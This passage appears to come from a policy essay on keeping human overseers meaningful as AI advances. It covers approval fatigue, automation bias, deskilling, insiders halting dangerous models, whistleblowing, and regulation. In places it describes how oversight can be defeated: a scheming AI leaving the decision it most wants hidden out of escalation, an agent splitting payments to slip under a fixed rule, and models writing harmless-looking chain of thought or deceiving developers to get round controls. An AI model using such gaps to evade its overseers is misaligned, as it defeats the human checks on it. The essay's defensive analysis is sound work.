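Medicine offers some support for deferring to AI, because adding a human does not always improve on the AI's performance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial in which AI helped doctors, but doctors working with AI still did not clearly outperform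 AI alone.

These trials used cases that experts could score. Nobody can score a decision about whether to halt a new model that way, and the AI giving the advice may be the model in question or a closely related one. The medical results are a good reason to let AI do more of the analysis, but they only weakly support letting it decide whether people should keep trusting it.

Kokotajlo expects, though not confidently, that powerful people will trust AIs too early and hand decisions over to them too late. AIs might then be able to take over while people were still slowing down their useful work. Even a trustworthy AI could have different long-term goals from the people it works for, which would be a reason for people to keep making the decisions.

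### What oversight rules take for granted

Governments have relied on human overseers for years without much evidence that they work. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, reviewed 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, some required that officials be free to overrule the machine, and some asked for "meaningful" human involvement.

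Green found that people mostly cannot oversee algorithms in the way these policies require. They defer to bad advice, and when they overrule an algorithm, they often make the result worse. The policies can therefore do harm by making a faulty system look safe and shifting the blame to the people overseeing it. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before starting.

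His evidence came mostly from older tools, such as scores predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. Research on people overseeing newer AI shows three ways a person can keep a position but lose real control over the work.

### Too many decisions and too little time

Suppose an official has eight hours to approve 400 decisions by AI agents, such as requests for access to restricted systems. If she takes no breaks, she has 72 seconds for each.

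In an October 2026 experiment, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues asked 36 people to complete six Python tasks each with a coding agent (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026). The agent's code contained a mistake that the supplied checks missed in two tasks, a mistake that made the checks fail in two others, and no mistake in the remaining two. In the first half of the session, participants fixed 28% of the mistakes that the checks missed. After seeing how they had done, they fixed 51% in the second half.

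They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. At 10.8 minutes each, the official would get through 44 decisions a day, and the agency would need nine officials to cover all 400. This is only a rough guide, because the times include getting the agent to write the code, and fixing a mistake takes time too. But 72 seconds is clearly too little time for decisions of similar difficulty.

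She could read fewer decisions and spend longer on each:

| What she reads | Time for each | What she misses |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 72 seconds | Mistakes that take longer to find |
| A random 40 | 12 minutes | About nine in ten of the bad decisions |
| The 20 that a rule or the AI escalates to her | 24 minutes | Every bad decision that nobody escalated |
| 10 escalated and 20 random | 24 minutes and 12 minutes | Most of the bad decisions that nobody escalated |

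If eight of each day's 400 decisions are seriously wrong, a random sample of 40 will contain none of them on 43% of days. Over five such days, the chance of seeing none falls to about 1%. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover that a system keeps making mistakes, though most of them will take effect in the meantime. It is a poor defence against a single catastrophic decision, which has a 90% chance of being left out of the sample. These figures are too optimistic unless she recognises every bad decision she reads, and the participants in the experiment missed more than half of the hidden mistakes.

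Escalation lets her spend her time on the decisions with the highest stakes, but someone has to choose which ones reach her. If the AI chooses, it will not flag dangers it fails to notice, and if it is scheming, it would leave out the decision it most wanted to hide. A fixed rule, such as escalating every payment above $1 million, is harder to manipulate, but an agent can evade it by splitting one payment into three smaller ones. Having her also review a random sample of decisions at least means that any decision might reach her.

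Constant requests for approval can also cause what *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Companies may use people's responses to train later models, so careless approvals could teach those models that mistakes are acceptable.

Better software may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. A new display showing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not make their final answers meaningfully more accurate.

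### Relying on AI for information and advice

Even an official who makes only one decision a week can depend entirely on AI. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post suggested the term "epistemic handoff" for when a president makes every decision himself but bases them all on an AI's briefings. If the AI leaves an alarming test result out of a briefing, he has no reason to ask for it.

People in this situation often do not realise how little they have checked. In the coding experiment, participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five on 79% of the tasks where they missed a hidden mistake. Asking an overseer whether she is sure is therefore nearly useless. Asking whether she checked more thoroughly than usual may be better, since Dissanayake and colleagues found that people rated themselves as more thorough on the tasks where they caught the mistake.

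Wrong advice can also lead people to make mistakes they would not have made alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

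A working hospital would probably stop using an AI that was wrong so often, so these figures exaggerate the everyday danger. They are more relevant to an AI that behaves well until people trust it.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a much smaller effect in an experiment with medical experts. The experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in tissue samples was above or below 25%, and then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. In another 29, the AI's estimate led them to correct a mistake. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so the rate when it was wrong must have been higher. Time pressure did not make the experts abandon correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

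The experts in that study first made their own estimate, which may have protected them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes that people are more likely to agree with an AI if they see its answer before forming their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work. If a company lets its safety lead approve a launch by pressing one button but requires her to write ten pages to delay it, the company is encouraging her to approve.

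People also ignore good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Both groups rejected correct AI advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The cadets followed bad advice less often than the public did, but were still reluctant to follow good advice. So automation bias is not universal, and simply telling officials to be more suspicious could make their decisions worse. The experiment did not cover problems the AI never mentioned, which would be the greater danger for the president with his briefings.

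### Losing the skill to work without AI

An overseer who no longer does the work may lose the ability to judge it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because automation leaves people to handle only the hardest situations, without the practice they need.

The evidence that using AI erodes experts' skills is mixed. The best-known study comes from Poland, where 19 experienced doctors began using AI to spot growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. But this was an observational study of 1,443 procedures, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection. The number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the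 doctors had lost skill.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. Inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI, but showed no lasting gain or loss once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* draws a similar conclusion from another study.

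The Norwegian trial is the stronger of the two studies with published figures here, but it is small, and most of the doctors did only about 100 procedures with AI. They still steered the instrument and examined the bowel themselves. A safety researcher who lets agents design, run and interpret her tests for two years gives up much more of her job than these doctors did.

The danger may be greater for people who have yet to learn the skill. *Brainrot* (2026) summarises a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers. Those with AI assistance understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they had used the AI passively. They were not significantly faster. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked an AI for help did worse after the researchers took it away. Weaker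 solvers may have asked more often, which would explain part of the gap. How much reasoning people still did themselves predicted their later skill better than how often they asked for help.

The safety leads of ten years from now will most likely come from today's junior engineers. In the coding experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden mistakes and beginners fixed 17%, though one group had only seven people and the other six. A company could maintain its current overseers' skills and still have nobody able to replace them.

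### Testing whether the person still matters

A company or regulator can test for all three problems before a disaster, for example by holding **drills without AI**. Once a quarter, the company could switch off the safety team's AI tools for a day and give the team the raw records of a test in which a model misbehaved. It would measure how long the team took to find the problem and decide whether to recommend a halt, and compare that with how long the same task takes on a normal day. Some drills should be unannounced so the team can't prepare for them. People may never again match AI's speed at writing code, so the drills should test whether they understand enough to stop a model safely.

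**Seeded errors** test attention during ordinary work. Airport screening software inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags to see whether staff notice. A company could slip a few bad recommendations into the safety lead's queue, with someone ready to cancel any she approved. The errors should be inconspicuous and arrive at irregular intervals. In the coding experiment, people caught 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases involved only six people, but the result suggests that an obvious error makes people more alert only briefly.

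The company should also include some unusual recommendations that are correct. Otherwise, a safety lead who rejected everything strange would get a perfect score, and the company would not notice the reluctance, found at West Point, to take good advice. A good score is only partly reassuring, because a capable model trying to hide something may hide it better than the people who design the test can.

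To test for **independent information**, an auditor could take the safety lead's last ten important decisions and ask what she knew that had not come through the AI. She might have read some raw transcripts, spoken to an engineer or seen results from another company's model. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a false missile warning, could have cited his own knowledge of the satellite system's faults. If her answer is "nothing" all ten times, she is in the president's position. She should also write down her view before opening the AI's recommendation, to show how often it changes her mind.

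**Counts of how often the person in the position overrules the AI** are the easiest figures to collect, but also the easiest to misread. If she overrules ten recommendations in 1,000, she is doing well if only those ten were bad, but badly if 50 were. A high count can also be worse than a low one. In a 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, Alex Albright found that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk scores.

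The count becomes useful when a second reviewer, who doesn't know what she decided, judges a random sample of the recommendations she accepted and the ones she rejected. If she accepts most of the bad recommendations, the company could give her fewer decisions, more staff, or time doing the work herself again. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends rotating overseers and adding deliberate pauses before important approvals. If none of this helps, the company should stop counting her signature as a safeguard.

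## Deciding to intervene and making it hold

A trusted insider who still understands the work has to decide when to use her position. If she waits for proof, the company may already be using the model by the time she acts, but if she stops work over every odd result, colleagues will soon start bypassing her. She is less likely to make either mistake if she decides beforehand what evidence calls for what response.

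### The evidence that should trigger action

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each held back a model without proof that it was dangerous. In August OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking ability (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, 2026). The company described its evidence as preliminary in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. In September it called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, 2026). Anthropic acted on even less evidence when Amodei announced on 30 November that training of its latest model would be delayed by at least six weeks, and said that no specific incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of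 its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

Company leaders can act on evidence this weak because they don't need anyone's permission. A safety lead has to persuade someone, and a written threshold makes that much easier. OpenAI had defined its critical level of hacking ability before it tested Astra, so staff only had to discuss whether the model might have reached that level, not whether reaching it mattered.

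How much evidence she needs also depends on what she wants to do. Suppose delaying a launch by a week costs $100 million and an accident would cost $10 billion. If the delay would certainly prevent the accident, it is worthwhile once the chance of an accident exceeds 1%. If it would prevent only half of such accidents, the chance must exceed 2%. A short delay therefore needs fairly little evidence, but a public accusation needs much more because nobody can take it back.

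| Evidence | First response |
|---|---|
| One odd test result | Read the raw records and repeat the test |
| A dangerous ability that testers cannot rule out | Hold the release or the next stage of training until they can |
| A model that deceives its developers or evades monitoring in ordinary use | Pause it first, then investigate |
| A missing test, report or approval that the rules require | Object in writing the same day and refuse to sign |
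| An order to hide results or give one person secret control | Avoid alerting whoever gave it; see a lawyer, then go to directors or the authorities |

Repeating a test is only useful if the repeat is large enough, so an engineer who reports that he "ran it again and it was fine" may have learned very little. If a model hid a mistake in four of 2,000 runs, the true rate may be about 0.2%. At that rate, there is a 67% chance that 200 new runs would show no hidden mistakes, but only a 2% chance that 2,000 new runs would show none.

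California's SB 53 also gives insiders an easily checked reason to intervene. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, says developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Most such incidents involve harm that has already happened, but the definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. An employee who sees this can ask whether the company has filed its report. If it has missed the deadline, she can report a breach of the law to the authorities, which is easier to prove than the risk of a future catastrophe.

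### Whom to consult

The best person to ask first is usually a colleague who understands the test and has no stake in the launch. The Tech Worker Handbook's *Working with Colleagues, Unions & Civil Society* recommends asking colleagues whether something really crosses a line. *How to Blow the Whistle and Still Have a Career Afterwards*, Gunsalus's guide to reporting scientific misconduct, separates deciding whether to report from how to do it. A safety lead can likewise begin by asking what would explain the result before she accuses anyone of ignoring it.

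She should speak to her own lawyer before she takes anything outside the company, because the company's lawyers owe their duty to the company. Encode's *Whistleblower Protections* warns that the law may restrict the public release of some material, and that reporting through a lawyer or a confidential submission to an agency is safer. For technical advice, *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders question independent experts anonymously without revealing confidential information. An expert who can't see the transcripts can tell her whether the pattern she describes would be alarming, but can't check that she has read the transcripts correctly.

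If a trusted person in a key position suspects that a chief executive is trying to seize power, consulting widely is dangerous, since anyone she asks may be involved. She should start with someone outside the chain of command. In every other case, the greater risk is that consultation uses up the time left to act. With a week until launch, she might allow a day for it.

### The steps and what each one costs

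It generally makes sense to begin with the steps that leave the others open.

| Step | What it can achieve | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Record an objection | Proof of what managers knew, and when | Very little, though it may mark her as a critic |
| Escalate to senior managers or directors | Gets the evidence to someone who can order a halt | Warns anyone who wants to remove her |
| Refuse to sign or do the work | A delay while the company finds someone else | Her post, and with it any halt authority |
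| Use halt authority | An immediate stop | Credibility, if she is wrong or someone overrules her |
| Tell a regulator | Outside scrutiny, and sometimes legal force | Trust at work, if the company finds out |
| Go public | Pressure from customers, voters and politicians | Her access to new evidence, and usually her job |

An employee has to record her objection early, because a memo written after her dismissal looks like revenge. Escalating is riskier than it seems. LawAI warns that companies can probably work out who used the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires, particularly if few people are allowed to use it. Directors also receive the channel's reports quarterly, which is too slow for a launch next week, so she would have to telephone a director. Before she does, her lawyer should know what she has seen, in case she loses access that afternoon.

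Someone with halt authority should use it before she threatens to resign or refuses other work, because she loses that authority if the company fires her. If she has no such authority, her power depends entirely on how hard she is to replace. Ganz and Koch want the law to protect people who refuse illegal orders, but that may not protect someone who refuses to help with a reckless launch, since the launch may be legal.

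An insider who confidentially tells a regulator may keep her position, and she can still go public later. But telling the regulator may not achieve much in time. According to LawAI, California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless a company has broken the law, and the state office that receives incident reports has no clear power to make a company change course. Even under the EU's rules, a response can take three months. For a regulator to help stop a launch, the insider needs to contact it well before the final week.

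Going public comes last because it rules out the most other options. American law offers little protection to people who do it, and even Ganz and Koch, who want stronger whistleblower laws, don't recommend adding such protection in the US because it has no precedent there. Jacob Coxon told the public that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all" (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*), but he lost access to Anthropic's test results when he resigned.

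Two situations call for a different order of steps. If a model is already escaping control, whoever has the authority to halt it should do so first and explain afterwards. If the person at the top is the danger, raising concerns internally may only help that person identify whom to dismiss.

### Preparing a stop that lasts

The OpenAI board of 2023 had the votes to dismiss its chief executive but no explanation that would keep the staff on its side. Someone who may have to stop a model should prepare the explanation and the practical details long before she needs them:

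- a draft stop order naming the systems it covers, including internal copies, and the people who can approve a restart
- engineers on every shift who have practised carrying it out
- phone numbers for a director, a lawyer and a regulator, kept where the company cannot lock her out
- a dated log of what she saw and whom she told, with company documents left on company systems unless her lawyer advises otherwise
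- enough savings to live on for several months, and immigration advice if she is not a citizen

The last item can determine whether someone speaks up. Ganz and Koch note that a foreign worker who loses her job may also lose her visa, which makes it hard to stay and fight the dismissal. They also cite self-reported figures putting median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity.

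Once the model is off, the pressure to restart it grows every day. The order should set a date for reviewing the decision but should not expire on that date, because opponents could then simply wait for it to lapse. A second person or body should confirm the order within perhaps three days, to correct any obvious mistake and to prevent anyone from ending the stop by wearing down one employee. The order should also name the test result that would justify a restart. OpenAI moved resources towards safety during its August pause, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). This probably helps a pause last, because staff who are fixing the problem have less reason to demand that training resume.

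### Why people in position often do nothing

Most warning signs have an innocent explanation, and people who are reluctant to confront their boss will find it. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, says people also commonly stay silent because they don't know the right channel, fear for their careers, or can't put their concern into words. Ganz, Koch and their colleagues think the main deterrent is the belief that nobody will act on a report. The evidence may also become harder to interpret as models improve. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than their developers will be able to trick them.

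People also tend to do what someone in authority tells them. In 1961 and 1962 Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, recruited members of the public for what he called a study of learning. An experimenter told each participant to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, and to raise the voltage each time. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the baseline version, participants could hear him cry out from the next room, and 25 of 40 continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

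Milgram ran many other versions, and Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 of them. Of 740 people, 43.6% went all the way, but the rate varied enormously:

| Version | Participants who continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else pressed the switch while the participant read out the questions | 37 of 40 |
| Baseline | 25 of 40 |
| The experimenter left the room | 9 of 40 |
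| Two experimenters disagreed about whether to continue | 4 of 20 |
| Two fellow participants, both actors, refused first | 4 of 40 |

Jerry Burger repeated part of Milgram's experiment in 2006 with 29 men and 41 women. For ethical reasons he stopped everyone at 150 volts, when the learner first protested. He chose that point because 79% of Milgram's participants who passed it had gone on to the end (Burger 2009, *Replicating Milgram*). Although the researchers had repeatedly reminded participants that they could stop (Discover, *In Repeat of Milgram's Electric Shock Experiment, People Still Pull the Lever*), 70% were willing to continue past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version (The Psychologist). A later replication, *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, found that 35 of 40 people pressed all ten buttons. Half of the 40 expected to change places with the learner afterwards,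 but this made no significant difference.

These percentages do not estimate how many safety leads would approve a dangerous model. Milgram's participants had known the experimenter for minutes, had no career at stake, and could hear somebody suffering, whereas the victims of a bad launch are hypothetical. The differences between the versions are more useful. Obedience was highest when participants did only part of the job, which is how nearly everyone at an AI company works. It was low when peers refused, which suggests that one open objection might free others to object. Burger's replication casts doubt on this, because obedience did not fall significantly when he had an actor refuse first. He used one actor where Milgram had used two, which may or may not explain the difference.

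Psychologists still disagree about why people obeyed. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* reviews several explanations, including a social norm against openly defying authority, the surprise of the situation, and a tendency to continue what one has started. A company can address each of these. It can require everyone at a launch meeting to state their strongest objection, so that objecting is no longer rude. Drills would reduce the surprise. Fixed stopping points during a model's training would force people to decide again whether to continue, even when each new version is only slightly more worrying than the last.

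Having several people in position can also make each of them less likely to act. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students listen over an intercom to what sounded like another student having a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85% of those who thought nobody else could hear went for help, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. If five people each have an independent 31% chance of helping, the chance that at least one does is 84%, about the same as for one person alone. An easy way to avoid this is to name one person who must act first and a second who takes over if the first hasn't acted by a set time.

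### When the most alarmed person decides

Making it easier for individuals to act increases the chance of the opposite mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of well-meaning people, any of whom can take an action alone. Each estimates its value with random error and goes ahead if it seems beneficial. A harmful action therefore happens if even one person overestimates its value enough to go ahead. The same mathematics applies when any one of them can block something good, so if every member of a safety team can halt a launch, the most alarmed member effectively decides whether it happens.

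Suppose nobody is selfish or unusually careless, but each person has a chance *p* of making this mistake. The chance that at least one of *N* people makes it is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If the harm is as large as one standard deviation of people's errors, one person acts wrongly about 16% of the time, but the chance that at least one person does is about 50% with four people and 58% with five.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. People can share their evidence before deciding. They can also require stronger evidence before acting when more people are able to act. In one version of the model, someone in a pair should act only if the benefit seems larger than 0.54 standard deviations, and someone in a group of four only if it seems larger than 1. Finally, they can defer to a vote or an institution.

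A reply on LessWrong, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, argues that people who allow for their own fallibility largely escape the unilateralist's curse. An experiment by Lewis, Allen and colleagues suggests that most people don't allow enough for it. In their game, any member of a group could force everyone to switch from one box to another, and only one box held a prize. In a simulation that Baldava built from their data in *Unilateralist*, players in a group of 50 switch once they are about 77% confident, although the best rule would be to wait until about 97%.

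Another critic, in *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, points to the original paper's concession that history does not clearly favour conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that other pressures to conform may have been so strong that a bias towards acting alone was useful. Milgram's results and the silence of many people inside AI companies make the second reply plausible.

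An insider can't tell much from her colleagues' silence, because they may have looked at the same result and judged it harmless, or each may be waiting for someone else. She can find out by asking them to write down their views separately before they discuss it. Since a pause, unlike a leak, can be reversed, one person might reasonably have the power to stop a run for three days, with a second person's agreement needed to extend it.

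### An estimate with illustrative numbers

A rough calculation shows how these problems combine. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, since nobody has measured them. For one position to prevent a disaster, five things must happen:

- a trusted person is in place (0.7)
- the warning gets out (0.6)
- the person judges it rightly (0.7)
- the person acts (0.6)
- the action holds (0.5)

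Multiplying these gives 0.088, so one insider succeeds about 9% of the time. With five fully independent insiders, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.088)^5, or about 37%.

But five insiders at one company are not independent. If they all rely on the same monitoring system, they will all miss any warning it fails to give, and if the same chief executive can reverse any stop, their stops will hold or fail together. If all five share the same chance of getting a warning and the same chance of a stop holding, the chance of success falls to about 25%, and adding more insiders can't raise it above 30% (0.6 × 0.5). If they also make the same judgement because they rely on the same AI-written summary, that ceiling falls to 21%.

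False alarms have to be weighed against this. If any one of five people can stop a launch, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly stopping a safe one, about 23% of safe launches will be stopped.

| Arrangement, with a shared warning and shared authority | Succeeds when a stop is needed | Stops a safe launch |
|---|---|---|
| One insider | 9% | 5% |
| Two insiders, either can stop | 15% | 10% |
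| Five insiders, any one can stop | 25% | 23% |
| Ten insiders, any one can stop | 29% | 40% |
| Five insiders, two must agree | 14% | 2% |
| Five insiders, any one can stop, warning gets out 80% of the time | 33% | 23% |
| Five insiders, any one can stop, action holds 70% of the time | 35% | 23% |

False alarms are more of a problem when danger is rare. Suppose 10 launches in 1,000 are dangerous. Five people who can each act alone would stop two or three of the dangerous ones and 224 of the 990 safe ones. If two of them had to agree, they would stop only about 22 safe launches, but just one or two dangerous ones. The first arrangement might be worth having if each false alarm delayed a launch by three days, but if the delay were three months, the company would soon abolish the posts.

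The numbers are guesses, but they show why the best improvement depends on how many insiders are already in place. Going from one insider to two adds about six percentage points, while making a lone insider's action 10 points more likely to hold adds less than two. With five insiders, adding a sixth adds only about 1.5 points, while making the action 10 points more likely to hold adds five, and making the warning 10 points more likely to get out adds four.

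A company with no safety lead, or only one, should therefore add one. A company that already has five would usually do better to give them raw test records, or to adopt a rule that a stopped model stays off during a dispute. A sixth lead should get her information from a different source and report to someone the chief executive can't overrule, so that she could succeed even when the other five fail together.

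## How people in key positions compare with technical and regulatory safeguards

Efforts to put trusted people in key positions compete with technical and regulatory safeguards for money and attention, and better monitoring or a new law might do more good than another safety lead. Technical safeguards are built into a model or the systems around it. They include alignment training, which is meant to give the model the aims its developers intend, monitoring of what the model does, and security measures that limit what it can access and protect it from theft. Regulatory safeguards are legal duties and powers, such as a duty to assess risks, required testing by outsiders, a limit on how fast a company may develop AI, or a government's power to halt training.

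### The same questions for each safeguard

| Question | People in key positions | Technical safeguards | Regulatory safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which failures does it cover? | Potentially all, including ones nobody foresaw | Misaligned systems and misuse by outsiders | Mainly companies that press on; weak if the government is the plotter |
| How fast does it work? | Minutes to weeks, once someone has the evidence | Seconds to minutes | Months or years to pass a law, then days to months to use it |
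| What does it cost? | Salaries, and delays from false alarms | Computing power, researchers' time and sometimes a less useful model | Delay for the companies covered, and an agency with expert staff |
| Who can switch it off? | Whoever controls jobs and access | The company, a thief with a copy, or a capable enough model | Legislators, courts, or officials who do not enforce it |
| How can outsiders check it? | Drills and records of past decisions | Planted misbehaviour and attempts to break in | Published reports, filing dates and penalties |
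| Does it reach foreign developers? | Only those that admit such people | Only if they copy the methods | If they do business where the law applies |
| Does it reach openly released models? | Before release | Mostly before release | Mostly before release |

Only technical safeguards are fast enough to stop an AI agent halfway through an attack, but whoever controls the model also controls them. If a chief executive secretly trains a model to be loyal to him, he can also decide what the monitoring checks for. An engineer who notices something odd in the training data might uncover the plot, as long as she is not part of it and has somebody to tell.

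Repealing a law is hard because it requires a public vote. But officials can stop enforcing it, and nobody may notice for months.

None of the three safeguards does much about a dangerous model once its developer has released it openly, because anyone with a copy can retrain it and no court can recall every copy. Foreign developers are nearly as hard to reach. Amodei, whose latest plan Parekh (2026) describes in *AI*, says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though it could only pass on warnings. Under one proposed treaty, the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and check compliance by tracking AI chips.

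### The limits of technical safeguards in 2026

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes a technical strategy for developers who cannot reliably align a model on the first attempt. They can still test the model for misalignment and correct what they find. This makes the technical problem easier, but someone has to decide what to do each time a test reveals a problem, and correcting the model may delay its launch.

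Companies have also struggled to apply methods they already have. Monitoring often relies on reading a model's chain of thought. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while doing something else. *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay by the head of an AI policy think tank, says Anthropic has accidentally trained a model this way more than once. The essay also cites SaferAI's rating of companies' safety practices, in which Anthropic scored highest, at 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices in the industry would score only 59%.

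Shlegeris, quoted in the essay, used to think preventing misalignment would take brilliant new insights. He now thinks about 40 known measures, none especially hard, would probably remove much of the problem, but he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies will find time for.

Anthropic's announcements in November show that its safeguards still needed a lot of work. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, improved. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. Its models found many of these issues, so the company's security now depends partly on the systems it is trying to secure.

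### Amodei's outline for a law

On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed five principles for legislation covering companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside bodies they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.
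3. Every frontier AI company would have to admit embedded evaluators with roughly employee-like access.
4. A significantly more capable model could not help to improve later ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen this wait.
5. An agency could stop companies from training or deploying models that passed set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

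The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds successively better AI. Anthropic has voluntarily begun a 14-day version. The power to block training goes well beyond Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, which compared frontier models to aircraft and mainly proposed mandatory tests and a power to block the models' release.

Amodei still opposes a general pause. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

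On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. But Parekh points out that they didn't specify a role for government or a means of enforcement.

### The critics on both sides

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain (Axios, cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). In September, Sacks had argued that product liability should discipline AI companies instead of a system of government approvals (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). Stricter liability rules begin in the EU on 9 December.

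Liability gives a company a reason to be careful without an official having to understand its models. But a court acts after the harm, and a company cannot pay for damage worth more than everything it owns. Partly for this reason, Amodei wants both liability and regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

Sacks also objected in October to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations as frontier, and he warned that this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). This is a fair criticism of any fixed threshold, because computing gets cheaper every year. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported that Anthropic's June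 framework had proposed reviewing its criteria at least once a year and eventually measuring capability instead.

Other critics think the outline is far too weak. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he welcomes most of the principles but estimates that they would buy little time:

| Measure | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
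|---|---|---|
| A wait of 60 to 90 days, required by law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it kept it up | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are median results from the group's model, and Lifland stresses that they are highly uncertain. The figures for the legal wait depend on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. He estimates that the effect of Anthropic's six-week training delay is only two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime.

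Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. He doubts that one or two years of American caution is enough time to learn to align superintelligent AI, and the American lead is too short for a longer slowdown unless China joins. He would also rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research than rely on capability thresholds. Amodei prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. A cap leaves less room for argument, since nobody can yet reliably say when a model is safe enough.

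### The laws in force and the bills in California

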